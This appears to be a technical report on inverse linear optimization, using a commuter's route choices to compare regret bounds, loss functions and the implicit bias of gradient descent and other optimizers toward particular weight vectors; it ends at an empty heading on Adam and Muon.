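The centroid method, by Gollapudi and others, uses the average of the weights that are still possible. Any cut through the centroid of a convex set removes at least 1/e of its volume, or about 37%. Shrinking the set to a width of about 1/T in all n directions therefore takes on the order of n ln T cuts, and any further mistakes are too small to matter. But the list of inequalities keeps growing, so finding the centroid takes more and more computation.

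*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) achieves the same bound without keeping the list. Its online Newton step summarizes past choices in a matrix that records how thoroughly they have tested each direction, then makes larger corrections in directions that have been tested less.

They also proved a lower bound. Suppose each of the n weights is set to 1/√n or −1/√n by a coin toss, and the options in round t differ only in feature t. Earlier choices give no information about the sign of that weight, so no method can do better than guess. If B is the largest difference that the choice of weights can make to a comparison of two options, the average loss in each of the first n rounds is B/4, and the total is at least Bn/4.

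The lower bound of Bn/4 is consistent with the √n bound in the table because the two results use different scales. The Bn/4 bound is for a fixed B, which requires larger menus as n grows. If every option's feature vector instead has length at most one, B is 4/√n in this example and the lower bound becomes √n.

With that limit on the options, *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (Cai, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) removed the ln T factor, proving that total regret need never exceed about 21n, however many rounds there are. An AI system found the main result, and the authors checked the proof. The method also keeps a matrix of tested directions, but it scales each update so that the sum of the squared steps never exceeds a fixed bound.

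*Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) then reached the optimal order √n with a randomized method, but the constant is about two million and a practical running time isn't guaranteed. *Optimal and Efficient Online Inverse Optimization* (Gupta, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2026) solved both problems. Its total is below 13√n, which is 130 for 100 weights, compared with a bound of about 2,080 from Cai and colleagues. The improvement comes from cancelling a matrix entry once the estimate has moved far from where it was when the method added that entry.

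Neither Cai and colleagues' method nor Gupta and colleagues' method tracks the consistent set, so their estimates may contradict choices the app has already recorded. Requiring consistency may even increase regret. *Online Inverse Integer Linear Optimization via Small-Gradient Skipping* (2026) cites a result that rules minimizing certain objectives over the consistent set have worst-case expected regret that grows like n ln T, even when the menus are independent random draws.

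A finite total doesn't imply a finite number of mistakes, since the app could keep making ever smaller ones. If the best option always wins by at least a fixed margin, the number of mistakes can be finite too, and *Small-Gradient Skipping* gives a bound on that number that grows with the inverse square of the margin.

These guarantees can also hold when the chooser makes mistakes. In *Minimax-Optimal Small-Loss Regret in Online Convex Optimization and Applications to Contextual Search*, Sakaue (2026) shows that the app's regret relative to the chooser's actual choices is at most of order √n + n^(1/4)√D, where D is the total utility the chooser loses through mistakes. If the chooser makes no mistakes and the observer knows that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, the bound falls to order ln(n + 1).

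Cai and colleagues note that low regret doesn't require identifying the weights. If the commuter only faces Monday's and Tuesday's menus, an app using weights of (1, 1) will have no regret, no matter how long it runs or which of the consistent weights are the true ones.

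## What losses with a finite minimum select

The incenter and circumcenter are explicit rules for picking a vector from the consistent set. A more common approach is to have a computer minimize a loss, which measures how badly a parameter vector explains the recorded choices. Some losses reach their lowest possible value at a vector of finite length. If many vectors reach that value, the one the computer returns depends on details unrelated to the commuter, such as where the search started.

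### Counting mistakes and measuring them

The 0-1 loss counts mistakes. It is 0 for a morning if the recorded choice is among the best options under θ, and 1 otherwise. The predictability loss generalizes the 0-1 loss to menus where some mistakes are closer than others. It is the distance from the recorded choice to the nearest option that is best under θ.

Both losses are zero throughout the consistent cone. They are also zero at θ = 0. Multiplying θ by a positive number changes neither.

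These losses are hard to minimize. A small change in θ usually has no effect on them, and they jump at the edge of the cone, so their slope doesn't show which way to move θ to reduce the loss. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues note that minimizing the predictability loss is NP-hard in general. Li, Wu and Mao (2025) report in *A Fenchel-Young Loss Approach to Data-Driven Inverse Optimization* that one earlier method tries every point on a grid. With ten weights and 20 values for each, that grid has about ten trillion points.

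The suboptimality loss measures the size of a mistake in units of utility. If x̂ is the recorded choice, the loss is

max θ·φ(x) − θ·φ(x̂),

where the maximum is over all options x in the menu. For a menu of two it equals max(0, −θ·d). Weights of (1, 3), for example, put the back road 1 unit ahead of the highway, so Monday's loss is 1.

This loss is convex. *Explicit Iteration Complexity of Exact Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Integer Linear Programs* (2026) notes that it is zero exactly when every recorded choice is optimal. Its minimizers are therefore the whole consistent cone, including the zero vector. Multiplying θ by α multiplies the loss by α, so *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) rescales the fitted parameters to a standard length before testing whether the algorithm can stop. Penalizing the length of θ can't select a useful minimizer, because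 only the zero vector would remain.

### Suboptimality and SPO regret

The suboptimality loss resembles regret but is computed with the estimated weights instead of the true ones. Suppose a commuter's true weights are (3, 1) and an app uses (1, 2). For a bus and a taxi that differ by (−4, 5), the app recommends the bus and the commuter takes the taxi. Under the app's weights the bus is 6 units better, so the suboptimality loss is 6. Under the true weights the taxi is 7 units better, so the regret is 7.

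An observer can calculate the 6 from the app's weights and the commuter's choice. The 7 requires the true weights.

Regret used as a training loss is called the SPO loss, after the "smart predict, then optimize" framework of Elmachtoub and Grigas. Sakaue and colleagues point out that this framework needs past objectives as training data. A navigation company that measures travel times after each trip has such data, since it can work out which route would have been fastest, but someone who sees only which route the commuter took does not. The SPO loss is also not convex in the estimated weights, so Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed a convex substitute.

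### The perceptron and its starting point

Sakaue and colleagues show that a subgradient descent step on the suboptimality loss is the same as the update in the simple online method, which adds a multiple of d to θ after each mistake. With a step size of 1, this method is the structured perceptron, and the suboptimality loss is also known as the structured perceptron loss.

Suppose the algorithm takes Monday and Tuesday in turn and updates only on strict mistakes, when θ·d is negative. Starting from (1, 0), it gets Monday right but Tuesday wrong, so it adds d₂ = (−1, 3) and reaches (0, 3). This gets Monday wrong, so it adds d₁ = (2, −1) and reaches (2, 2), which explains both choices. The next table shows where the algorithm ends from this and three other starting points.

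| Start | Later vectors | Ratio θ₂/θ₁ at the end | Thursday | Bus or taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 3), (2, 2) | 1 | tie | bus |
| (0, 1) | (2, 0), (1, 3), (3, 2) | 0.67 | tunnel | taxi |
| (10, 0) | (9, 3) | 0.33 | tunnel | taxi |
| (0, 0) | none | undefined | tie | tie |

The starting points (1, 0) and (10, 0) describe the same preferences but lead to different recommendations. The longer vector changes direction less with each update, so it stops as soon as it reaches the edge of the cone.

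Starting from zero, the algorithm makes no strict mistakes, so it never moves. If it also updates on ties, it passes through (2, −1), (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, 4) and stops at (4, 3).

It always stops eventually if some vector gives every choice a positive margin. Bao, Sakaue and Takezawa (2025), in *Any-stepsize Gradient Descent for Separable Data under Fenchel-Young Losses*, build on the classic argument for this. Let w be a unit vector under which every choice has a margin of at least γ, and let R be the length of the longest d. Each update raises θ·w by at least γ. It raises the squared length of θ by at most R², because the algorithm only adds d when θ·d is zero or negative. After t updates from zero,

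γt ≤ θ·w ≤ ‖θ‖ ≤ R√t,

so t is at most R²/γ². For the commuter, R² is 10 and the largest possible γ is 1, so there are at most 10 updates. The argument shows that the algorithm will find a consistent vector, but not which one.

*On Correcting Inputs* (Daumé, Khuller and colleagues, 2015) describes the perceptron's update as relatively imprecise. The paper studies sentence parsing, where each sentence has exponentially many possible parses and correcting one wrong guess may achieve little. Its alternative is the smallest change to θ that puts the right answer ahead of every other by a fixed margin. Starting from (1, 3), the perceptron would respond to Monday's choice by moving θ to (3, 2), while the smallest change that gives the highway a margin of 1 moves θ only to (1.8, 2.6).

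### Required margins

The structured hinge loss builds a margin into the loss itself. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues call their version the augmented suboptimality loss. It is

max [θ·φ(x) + m(x)] − θ·φ(x̂),

where m(x) is the margin by which the recorded choice should beat option x, and is zero for the recorded choice. For a menu of two, it equals max(0, m − θ·d).

The zero vector now has a loss of m, so it is no longer a minimizer. A vector inside the cone has zero loss only if every observed choice outscores its alternatives by the required margin. But any vector strictly inside the cone meets this condition once it is long enough, so the loss alone still doesn't determine a direction. A small penalty on the length of θ determines one by selecting the shortest vector that meets all the margins.

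If both margins are 1, the conditions are

2θ₁ − θ₂ ≥ 1

−θ₁ + 3θ₂ ≥ 1,

and the shortest solution is (0.8, 0.6), a ratio of 0.75. If each margin equals the length of its d, the solution is the incenter, with a ratio of 0.867. The two disagree about the bus and the taxi. The bus wins when the ratio is above 0.8, so unit margins lead to the taxi and the incenter's margins lead to the bus.

For any positive margins m₁ and m₂, the shortest solution is

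((3m₁ + m₂)/5, (m₁ + 2m₂)/5).

Doubling both margins doubles the weights without changing their direction. Changing m₂ relative to m₁ does change the direction, and suitable margins can produce any direction strictly inside the cone. The bus ranks above the taxi when Tuesday's margin is more than 7/6 of Monday's.

An observer therefore has to justify the margins on grounds other than the commuter's choices. Unit margins treat every wrong answer as equally bad. They also put θ at a larger angle from boundaries with short feature differences. In the example, (0.8, 0.6) is 26.6 degrees from Monday's boundary, whose feature difference is shorter, and 18.4 degrees from Tuesday's. For complicated choices such as delivery routes, a common margin is the number of components on which two solutions differ. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues show that with this margin, and features that are linear in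 the decision, their method reduces to an earlier one, maximum margin planning.

Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022) point out in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses* that the hinge is also never smaller than the margin assigned to the option θ predicts. With unit margins, a low average hinge loss therefore guarantees few mistakes. They warn that the bound is generally far from tight, so minimizing the hinge may not minimize the number of mistakes.

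### Penalty strength

The penalty must also be weak enough. Suppose the observer minimizes

(k/2)‖θ‖² + ½[max(0, 1 − θ·d₁) + max(0, 1 − θ·d₂)].

The penalty pulls θ towards zero with strength k, and each morning pulls it along d with strength at most ½. To hold θ at (0.8, 0.6), Monday's pull must be 0.6k and Tuesday's 0.4k. Since 0.6k can be at most ½, k can be at most 5/6. With a stronger penalty, Monday's margin falls below 1.

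| k | Weights | Ratio | Monday's margin | Thursday | Bus or taxi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.75 | 1 | tunnel | taxi |
| 1 | (0.65, 0.55) | 0.85 | 0.75 | tunnel | bus |
| 2 | (0.275, 0.425) | 1.55 | 0.125 | ferry | bus |
| 4 | (0.125, 0.25) | 2 | 0 | ferry | bus |

When k is above 2.5, both mornings have their full effect on θ, which points along d₁ + d₂ = (1, 2). This direction is on the edge of the cone, where the highway and the back road tie, so the penalty puts θ on the boundary it was supposed to keep θ away from.

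A strong penalty can even push θ out of the cone. Suppose the observer records Tuesday's choice twice. This changes neither the consistent set nor the solution under a weak penalty. But with a strong enough penalty, θ now points along d₁ + 2d₂ = (0, 5), which wrongly predicts the back road on Monday.

*Bias of Homotopic Gradient Descent for the Hinge Loss* (2019) restates a general result: if some vector can meet all the margins, every penalty below a certain threshold gives the same solution as an infinitesimal penalty. Because the threshold depends on the data, the paper's method gradually reduces the penalty during training, and the paper proves that the averaged weights converge to that solution.

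Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest choosing the penalty by testing the fitted weights on choices left out of the training data. This would rule out values of k that put θ on or beyond the edge of the cone. It can't distinguish k = 0.5 from k = 2 if the test choices come from Monday's and Tuesday's menus, because both fitted vectors predict those choices perfectly.

### Smooth losses with a separation margin

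The hinge has a kink where the margin reaches m. Smoother losses come from imagining that the chooser may mix options and has some taste for mixing. If Ω(x) is the cost of a mixture x, the loss is

max [θ·φ(x) − Ω(x)] − [θ·φ(x̂) − Ω(x̂)].

This is a Fenchel-Young loss. Sakaue and colleagues show that the suboptimality loss is the special case where Ω is zero for every option on the menu and infinite otherwise.

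For a menu of two, let μ be the share of the rejected option in the mixture, and let the chooser get a bonus of μ(1 − μ) for mixing. The best share is then (1 − θ·d)/2 when θ·d is between −1 and 1. It is exactly zero when θ·d is 1 or more. The result is the two-option case of the sparsemax loss:

- zero if θ·d is at least 1
- (1 − θ·d)²/4 if θ·d is between −1 and 1
- −θ·d if θ·d is below −1.

Bao and colleagues define the separation margin of a loss as the smallest m such that the loss is zero whenever θ·d is at least m. It is 1 for this loss and for the unit hinge. The logistic loss has none, because it stays positive however large θ·d becomes. A family of losses based on Tsallis entropy connects losses that have a separation margin to the logistic loss. For a parameter q above 1, the margin is q/(q − 1), which is 2 when q is 2 and 11 when q is 1.1. As q approaches 1, the margin grows without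 limit and the loss approaches the logistic loss.

The next table compares the losses on a menu of two.

| Loss | Formula | On the consistent cone | At θ = 0 | Multiplying θ by α > 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-1 | 1 if θ·d < 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | no effect |
| suboptimality (structured perceptron) | max(0, −θ·d) | 0 | 0 | multiplies the loss by α |
| structured hinge | max(0, m − θ·d) | 0 only if θ·d ≥ m | m | lowers a positive loss if θ·d > 0, raises it if θ·d < 0 |
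| sparsemax | (1 − θ·d)²/4 near the boundary | 0 only if θ·d ≥ 1 | 1/4 | same as the hinge |
| SPO regret | true utility lost | 0 inside the cone, on observed menus | depends on how ties are broken | no effect |

The main result of Bao and colleagues is that gradient descent from zero can drive many Fenchel-Young losses towards zero with any fixed step size, if some vector separates the data. A separation margin stops θ from growing without limit, while each step turns θ further towards a vector that fits. Making the average loss 100 times smaller multiplies the bound on the number of steps by about 100 for the logistic loss, but by only 10 for sparsemax and about 4.6 for a loss based on Rényi entropy.

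They leave open whether gradient descent on such losses also converges to the max-margin direction, which for the commuter is (0.8, 0.6). With very small steps on the sparsemax loss, gradient descent from zero ends at (0.8, 0.6), but from (3, 0) it ends at (2.6, 1.2), where the ratio of the second component to the first is 0.46 instead of 0.75. Monday's margin is already large enough at (3, 0) that only Tuesday's choice contributes to the gradient, so θ moves along d₂ until Tuesday's margin is 1.

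*To Each Optimizer a Norm, To Each Norm its Generalization* (2020) gives similar counterexamples for the squared hinge. In one version, the feature differences are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the shortest vector with unit margins is (1, 0.5). If gradient descent starts at (0, 2), the second choice already has a margin of 1.6, so only the first choice contributes to the gradient. The second weight therefore stays at 2 whatever the step size, and descent never reaches the shortest vector.

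Starting from zero doesn't solve the problem in general either. Suppose the differences are (1, 0) and (2, 1), so the shortest vector with unit margins is (1, 0). Minimizing the sparsemax loss from zero with very small gradient steps leads to about (1, 0.11). The gradient from the second choice initially raises the second weight. That gradient becomes zero once the choice has a margin of 1, and nothing lowers the second weight afterward.

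One way around this is to add a penalty to the loss. *Implicitly Maximizing Margins with the Hinge Loss* (2020) proves that gradient descent on a modified loss, the complete hinge loss, converges to the max-margin direction under certain conditions on the data and the step size. Bao and colleagues explain that this loss behaves like the hinge until it reaches zero, then adds a penalty designed to finish turning θ toward that direction.

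### Choices that no parameter explains

If the recorded choices contradict each other, the minimum loss is above zero, and minimizing any of the losses means accepting some violations to reduce others. Suppose a commuter whose true weights are (1, 1), a ratio of 1, makes logit errors. They take the highway on 73 of 100 Mondays and the river road on 88 of 100 Tuesdays.

| Loss | Ratio θ₂/θ₁ it selects |
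|---|---|
| 0-1, counting ties as mistakes | anything between 1/3 and 2 |
| 0-1, counting ties as correct (θ = 0 excluded) | 2 |
| suboptimality, weights sum to 1 | 2 |
| hinge with unit margins | 0.75 |
| sparsemax | 0.93 |

The 0-1 loss, like maximum score, weights every mistake equally, so it can't distinguish between the vectors strictly inside the cone, which all make 39 mistakes. At a ratio of 2, Monday's routes tie. If ties count as correct, that ratio fits every Monday and leaves only 12 mistakes. Li and colleagues avoid this by assuming that ties almost never occur.

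The suboptimality loss weighs each mistake by its size under the fitted weights, and a correct choice adds zero however wide its margin. The 73 highway choices add nothing as long as the highway is at least as good as the back road. Each of the other 27 adds the full amount of the highway's advantage, so the loss on these choices is smallest when the two roads tie. With only Monday's data, the best fit would be an exact tie even if the commuter had taken the back road just once in 100 mornings. With both menus, no ratio makes both pairs tie, and tying Monday's pair reduces the loss more. The total loss is 20 at a ratio of 2 and 25.5 at the true ratio.

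Sakaue and colleagues prove that averaging the weights from an online algorithm gives an expected suboptimality loss at most slightly above that of the true weights, even if the choices are not optimal. But other weights can have a lower suboptimality loss than the true weights and still give worse advice, as the commuter's data show.

The hinge loss is positive when the chosen option ties or wins narrowly, as well as when it loses. On each menu, moving the margin from 0 to 1 lowers the loss on the majority's choices by more than it raises the loss on the minority's, and the total is lowest at a margin of exactly 1. The minimizer is therefore (0.8, 0.6) even without a penalty. The size of each majority has no effect on it, as in the maximum score model. The size does affect the minimizer of the sparsemax loss, which sets the margin to 2q − 1 on a menu where a fraction q of the choices go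 to the better option. This gives 0.46 for Mondays and 0.76 for Tuesdays. These margins would be exactly right if choice probabilities rose linearly with the margin, but here they follow the logit curve, so the answer is slightly wrong.

With three or more options, the hinge can fail to find the most popular one. Suppose a commuter takes three routes on 40%, 35% and 25% of mornings, and the observer can give each route any score. Starting from equal scores, raising the first route's score by a small amount t lowers the unit-margin hinge loss by t on 40% of mornings and raises it by t on the other 60%. Equal scores therefore give a lower average loss, even though the first route is the most popular. Nowak-Vila and colleagues recall that the hinge reliably finds the most popular option only if that option's share is at least half. They extend this condition to every margin that is a distance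 between options. For some margins, such as the distance between ratings on an ordered scale, the hinge minimizes the expected error without this condition.

Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues repeat their simulation using ten items and eight constraints, and make the training choices inconsistent by adding small random errors to the costs before each one. They add no errors before the test choices. The augmented suboptimality loss and an ellipsoidal version of it give results closer to the true costs, the correct decisions and the lowest achievable cost than the plain suboptimality loss, the predictability loss or a cutting-plane method.

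Producing the results took 230 seconds with the suboptimality loss and 241 with the augmented loss, so the margin adds almost no computing time. The predictability loss took 6,192 seconds. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the margin from that of the normalization, because it used a weak length penalty with the augmented loss, but no penalty with the suboptimality loss, for which it fixed the largest absolute weight at 1. The errors were also small, with a standard deviation of 0.05 for costs between −1 and 1.

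Larger errors can put a recorded choice outside the menu, for example when a driver visits the same customer twice but the model allows only one visit. The augmented loss can then be negative. Zattoni Scroccaro and colleagues suggest replacing negative values with zero, which in effect ignores those records whenever θ already explains them well enough.

Li and colleagues add larger errors to the decisions and compare a smooth Fenchel-Young loss with older methods. In one simulation, the objective contains a known term, so the scale of θ affects the choices. With 1,000 observations, the total error in θ was 0.38 for the smooth loss and 4.56 for a method equivalent to the suboptimality loss, although the regrets were only 0.01 and 0.03, respectively. In another simulation, the suboptimality estimates shrank almost to zero, and their parameter error was 5.50, compared with 2.19 for the smooth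 loss. Both methods still produced perfect decisions. The best choice in that simulation depended only on the sign of each weight, so the choices contained no information about the sizes of the weights, and the smooth loss's lower parameter error means little.

The decisions differed more in their test on travel times in Los Angeles. They computed the shortest paths between areas of the city and tried to recover how weather and other conditions affect the travel time on 93 road links. With two years of data, the relative regret was 0.84% for the smooth loss and 30.4% for the method equivalent to the suboptimality loss.

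Minimizing any of these losses means trying to reproduce what the chooser did, including the mistakes. Kitaoka (2026), in *Outperformance Inverse Optimization*, argues that fitting suboptimal choices this way produces "compromise weights", and instead looks for weights whose best option is at least as good as the recorded one on every feature. Kitaoka's loss is the highest utility on the menu minus the highest utility among options that are at least as good as the recorded one on every feature. For example, the commuter's best choice on the linear menu was (2, 4), but the commuter might have settled for (1.9, 3.9). The suboptimality loss would then be positive for all nonzero weights in the cone, while Kitaoka's loss would be zero for all of them because (2, 4) is better on both features.

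The new loss beat the suboptimality loss in 14 of 15 comparisons, across five experiments with three optimization methods each. The comparisons used the criterion the new loss was designed for, which is how far the predicted options fell short of the recorded ones on each feature. The new loss also has a problem similar to the zero-vector problem. If the chooser must pick a fixed number of items from a list, equal weights make every selection tie, so the loss is zero whatever the chooser picked.

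## What gradient training selects when the loss has no finite minimum

The hinge and sparsemax losses stop falling once every recorded choice wins by a large enough margin. The logistic loss never stops. For a menu of two it is

log(1 + exp(−θ·d)),

which is minus the logarithm of the probability that a logit chooser with weights θ would make the recorded choice. Longer menus add one exponential for each rejected option, and machine learning calls the result the softmax or cross-entropy loss.

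Weights of (0.8, 0.6) give each of the commuter's two choices a margin of 1 and a total loss of 0.63. Weights of (8, 6) represent the same preferences but raise each margin to 10 and lower the total loss to 0.00009. Lengthening any vector strictly inside the consistent cone lowers the loss, but no finite vector brings it to zero. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that if some vector gives every choice a positive margin and the steps are small enough, gradient descent drives the loss to zero, and the length of θ and every margin grow without limit.

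### Length as a record of training time

Suppose an observer starts from (0, 0) and runs gradient descent on the sum of the two mornings' losses with a step size of 0.01. The table shows the weights at different stages. The fifth column shows the share of Mondays on which a logit chooser with these weights would take the back road.

| Steps | Weights | Ratio θ₂/θ₁ | Total loss | Back-road Mondays | Thursday | Bus or taxi |
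|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.005, 0.01) | 2 | 1.37 | 50% | ferry | bus |
| 10 | (0.05, 0.09) | 1.76 | 1.27 | 50% | ferry | bus |
| 100 | (0.55, 0.56) | 1.02 | 0.74 | 37% | ferry | bus |
| 1,000 | (2.25, 1.79) | 0.798 | 0.11 | 6% | tunnel | taxi |
| 10,000 | (4.2, 3.2) | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.6% | tunnel | taxi |
| 1,000,000 | (7.9, 6.0) | 0.76 | 0.0001 | 0.006% | tunnel | taxi |

An observer who stops training after 100 steps would report that the commuter barely prefers the highway and often takes the wrong road, while one who stops after 10,000 would report that the commuter has strong preferences and almost never does. Both observers used the same two choices, so their reports differ only because they trained for different numbers of steps.

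A penalty on the length of θ stops its growth, but the penalty then sets the scale. If the observer adds (k/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, the best weights are (0.48, 0.47) for k = 1 and (3.1, 2.4) for k = 0.01. If the commuter made logit choices, their mistakes would limit the length, but argmax labels contain no mistakes.

Soudry and colleagues show the same growth in a neural network trained to classify images. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The share of validation images that the network got wrong fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on the validation set rose from 0.52 to 1.18 because the network became more confident when it was wrong.

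Bao and colleagues leave open whether this endless growth has benefits, and note that very long weights may make a model overconfident.

### The limiting direction

Although the length diverges, the direction settles down. The main theorem of Soudry and colleagues says that after t steps

θ(t) = θ̂ log t + a remainder,

where θ̂ is the shortest vector that gives every recorded choice a margin of at least 1. For almost every dataset the remainder stays bounded, and in the exceptional cases it grows at most like log log t. Either way, the direction of θ tends to that of θ̂, the maximum-margin direction. For the commuter this is (0.8, 0.6), the solution that the hinge loss selects under a weak penalty.

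In gradient descent, each choice pulls θ along its own d, with a strength close to exp(−θ·d) once the margins are large. If one choice has a margin of 10 and another a margin of 20, the first pulls about 22,000 times as hard. In the long run, only the choices with the smallest margin, called the support vectors, still move θ. The starting point becomes negligible as θ grows, so θ ends up as a sum of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Rescaled so that its smallest margin is 1, a sum of this form with equal margins on the support vectors and larger margins on all other choices meets the conditions for the shortest vector whose margins are all at least 1.

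Both of the commuter's choices are support vectors, because (0.8, 0.6) = 0.6d₁ + 0.4d₂. To keep θ moving in this direction, Monday's pull must be 1.5 times Tuesday's, so Monday's margin must stay about log 1.5, or 0.41, below Tuesday's. Both margins grow like log t while this gap stays constant, so their ratio approaches 1, but very slowly.

Soudry and colleagues prove that the loss falls like 1/t, while the error in the direction shrinks only like 1/log t for almost every dataset, so the observer has to square the number of steps to halve that error. The limiting direction doesn't depend on the starting point or the step size, as long as the step size is small enough. This is an advantage over the perceptron and the sparsemax loss, whose solutions depended on where the search started. The theorem also has a softmax version, in which each label has its own weight vector and the recorded label's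 score must exceed every other label's score by at least 1.

### Early stopping

At θ = (0, 0) every choice has weight ½ in the gradient, so the first step goes along d₁ + d₂ = (1, 2). This direction lies on the edge of the cone and has a ratio of 2, while the limiting direction has a ratio of 0.75. As training moves the ratio from 2 toward 0.75, the app's recommendations change twice, from the ferry to the tunnel after about 110 steps and from the bus to the taxi after about 920.

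As with the strength of a penalty, the observer can't decide when to stop by testing the weights on held-out choices from the same two menus, because the weights predict both mornings correctly from the second step onwards. The logistic loss on those choices keeps falling for as long as training continues. Suppose the held-out data also include a morning when the commuter took the bus instead of the taxi. The limiting direction gets this choice wrong, with a margin of −0.2 for (0.8, 0.6), so the loss on it eventually grows like 0.2 log t. Soudry and colleagues prove that the held-out loss grows logarithmically whenever the maximum-margin direction misclassifies a held-out example, and they recommend watching the error rate instead. But an observer who has seen the commuter take the bus should use that choice to narrow the cone, not to decide when to stop.

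Early stopping also lets redundant choices affect the learned parameters. The observer could already predict Wednesday's choice of the express lane, which has a difference of (7, −1), from Monday's and Tuesday's choices. Adding it to the training data changes neither the consistent set nor the limit, since its margin at (0.8, 0.6) is 5. But the first step now goes to a multiple of (8, 1), which lies outside the cone and wrongly predicts the toll bridge on Tuesday.

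Repeated choices have a similar effect. If the observer records Tuesday's choice ten times, the limiting ratio is still 0.75, but after a million steps the ratio is 0.83 instead of 0.76, and the app still recommends the bus. The ratio would take nearly 700 million steps to fall below 0.8. For such a dataset, the theorem's limit is a poor guide to the weights anyone would actually use.

A single error can change the direction that θ tends to. Suppose the commuter takes the highway on 99 of 100 Mondays and the river road on all 100 Tuesdays. The loss on Mondays is now lowest at a margin of log 99, or about 4.6, while Tuesday's margin still grows without bound. The direction of θ therefore tends to (1, 2), the ratio at which Monday's two routes tie.

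### Losses with other tails

Penalized training leads to the same direction as gradient descent. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2003), in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, give a condition on the loss under which the best weights tend to the maximum-margin direction as the penalty vanishes, and the logistic loss meets it. More generally, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, consider any smooth convex loss that never reaches its minimum. They prove that if gradient descent with small enough steps converges in direction, then the vector with the lowest loss among those of length at most B converges to the same direction as B grows. We can therefore find the only direction training can converge to by solving this simpler problem.

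That limit depends on how fast the loss falls at large margins. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2019) shows that training still tends to the maximum margin if the loss falls faster than every power of the margin, provided that the weights and gradients converge in direction and some technical conditions hold. This covers the logistic loss and the probit loss, which comes from normally distributed errors in utility. If the loss falls only like a power of the margin, training generally tends to a different limit.

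For the commuter, suppose the loss on each choice is close to 1/(θ·d) at large margins. Doubling θ then halves the loss on both choices, so the best direction is the same at every length, and its ratio is 0.81. If the loss falls like 1/(θ·d)² instead, the ratio is 0.79. The bus beats the taxi above 0.8, so the same choices lead to recommending the bus under the first loss and the taxi under the second.

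Ji and colleagues argue for exponential tails with an example in which a distant cloud of points pulls the weights away from the maximum margin under two power-law losses but not under the exponential loss. The argument works if the goal is a large margin, but an observer who wants the commuter's true weights has no reason to assume they have the largest margin.

### Noise in the weights

Besides the tail of the noise model, the limit also depends on whether the noise is larger for some pairs of options than for others. The derivation below is this report's own.

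Suppose a chooser's priorities fluctuate, so that on a given morning they act on θ + sz instead of θ. Each entry of z is an independent standard normal draw, and s is the noise's standard deviation. A perturbed-optimizer loss for this chooser is the average, over draws of z, of

max (θ + sz)·φ(x) − (θ + sz)·φ(x̂),

where x̂ is the recorded choice and the maximum is over all options x in the menu. For a menu of two, this is the average of max(0, −(θ + sz)·d). The quantity (θ + sz)·d is normal with mean θ·d and standard deviation s‖d‖. If we write u for θ·d/(s‖d‖), the loss is

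s‖d‖ [f(u) − uF(−u)],

where f is the standard normal density and F its cumulative distribution function. For large u, the bracket is close to f(u)/u², so apart from that slowly varying factor the loss decays like

exp(−(θ·d)²/(2s²‖d‖²)).

Let θ have length B, and let B grow. The exponent for each choice is −B²/(2s²) times the squared sine of the angle between θ and that choice's boundary. The choice with the smallest angle soon accounts for almost all of the loss, so the best direction makes the smallest angle as large as possible. This direction is the incenter, with a ratio of 0.867. By the theorem of Ji and colleagues, gradient descent with small enough steps must also tend to the incenter if its direction converges. The app then recommends the bus, whereas under the logistic loss it recommends the taxi.

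Weights of (4, 3), which point in the direction the logistic loss selects, show why the answers differ. Both margins are 5, so a logit chooser would err on 0.7% of mornings with either menu. If the noise instead acts on the weights with s = 1, its standard deviation is 2.24 on Mondays and 3.16 on Tuesdays, because Tuesday's routes differ more in their features. The chooser would then err on about 1.3% of Mondays and 5.7% of Tuesdays. At (8, 6), the Tuesday error rate is about 200 times the Monday rate. Tuesday's choice therefore contributes much more to the gradient, which turns θ towards savings until the two angles are equal.

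The result assumes that the noise acts on θ itself. If normal noise of equal spread affected each option's utility instead, the utility difference would have the same standard deviation for every pair, and the limit would again be 0.75. The first model fits a commuter whose priorities fluctuate, while the second might fit one who misreads timetables. We can't tell from the commuter's choices which model is right, because an argmax chooser makes neither kind of error. Both models give the same first step here, since at θ = (0, 0) each choice again pulls along d with strength ½, and their directions differ only later in training.

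### Other optimizers

The direction can differ between algorithms that minimize the same loss. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Sign descent changes every weight by the same amount, up or down. Coordinate descent changes only the weight with the steepest slope.

Suppose the observer sees the commuter choose once, taking a ring road over a side street that is 2 points worse on speed and 1 point worse on savings. The difference is (2, 1). The observer learns almost nothing about how the commuter trades speed against savings, because the ring road is better on both. Yet starting from zero, gradient descent moves along (2, 1), which weights speed twice as much as savings; sign descent moves along (1, 1), which weights them equally; and coordinate descent moves along (1, 0), which gives savings no weight.

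Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) prove the general rule for the exponential loss, exp(−θ·d), in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*. Each of these algorithms is steepest descent for some norm, or way of measuring length: ordinary length for gradient descent, the largest absolute weight for sign descent, and the sum of the absolute weights for coordinate descent. With small enough steps, the smallest margin divided by the algorithm's own norm of θ tends to its largest possible value, again regardless of the starting point.

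With the commuter's original two mornings, all three algorithms tend to a ratio of 0.75. Raising either morning's margin while holding the other fixed requires raising both weights, so the shortest vector has both margins at exactly 1 under all three norms. This agreement is particular to the example. When the choices leave more freedom, as with the ring road, the result depends on the norm.

AdaGrad divides each weight's step by a running total of its past slopes. Gunasekar and colleagues show that these totals stay bounded, so early steps have a lasting influence. The limit can therefore depend on both the starting point and the step size, even with the exponential loss.

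### Adam and Muon

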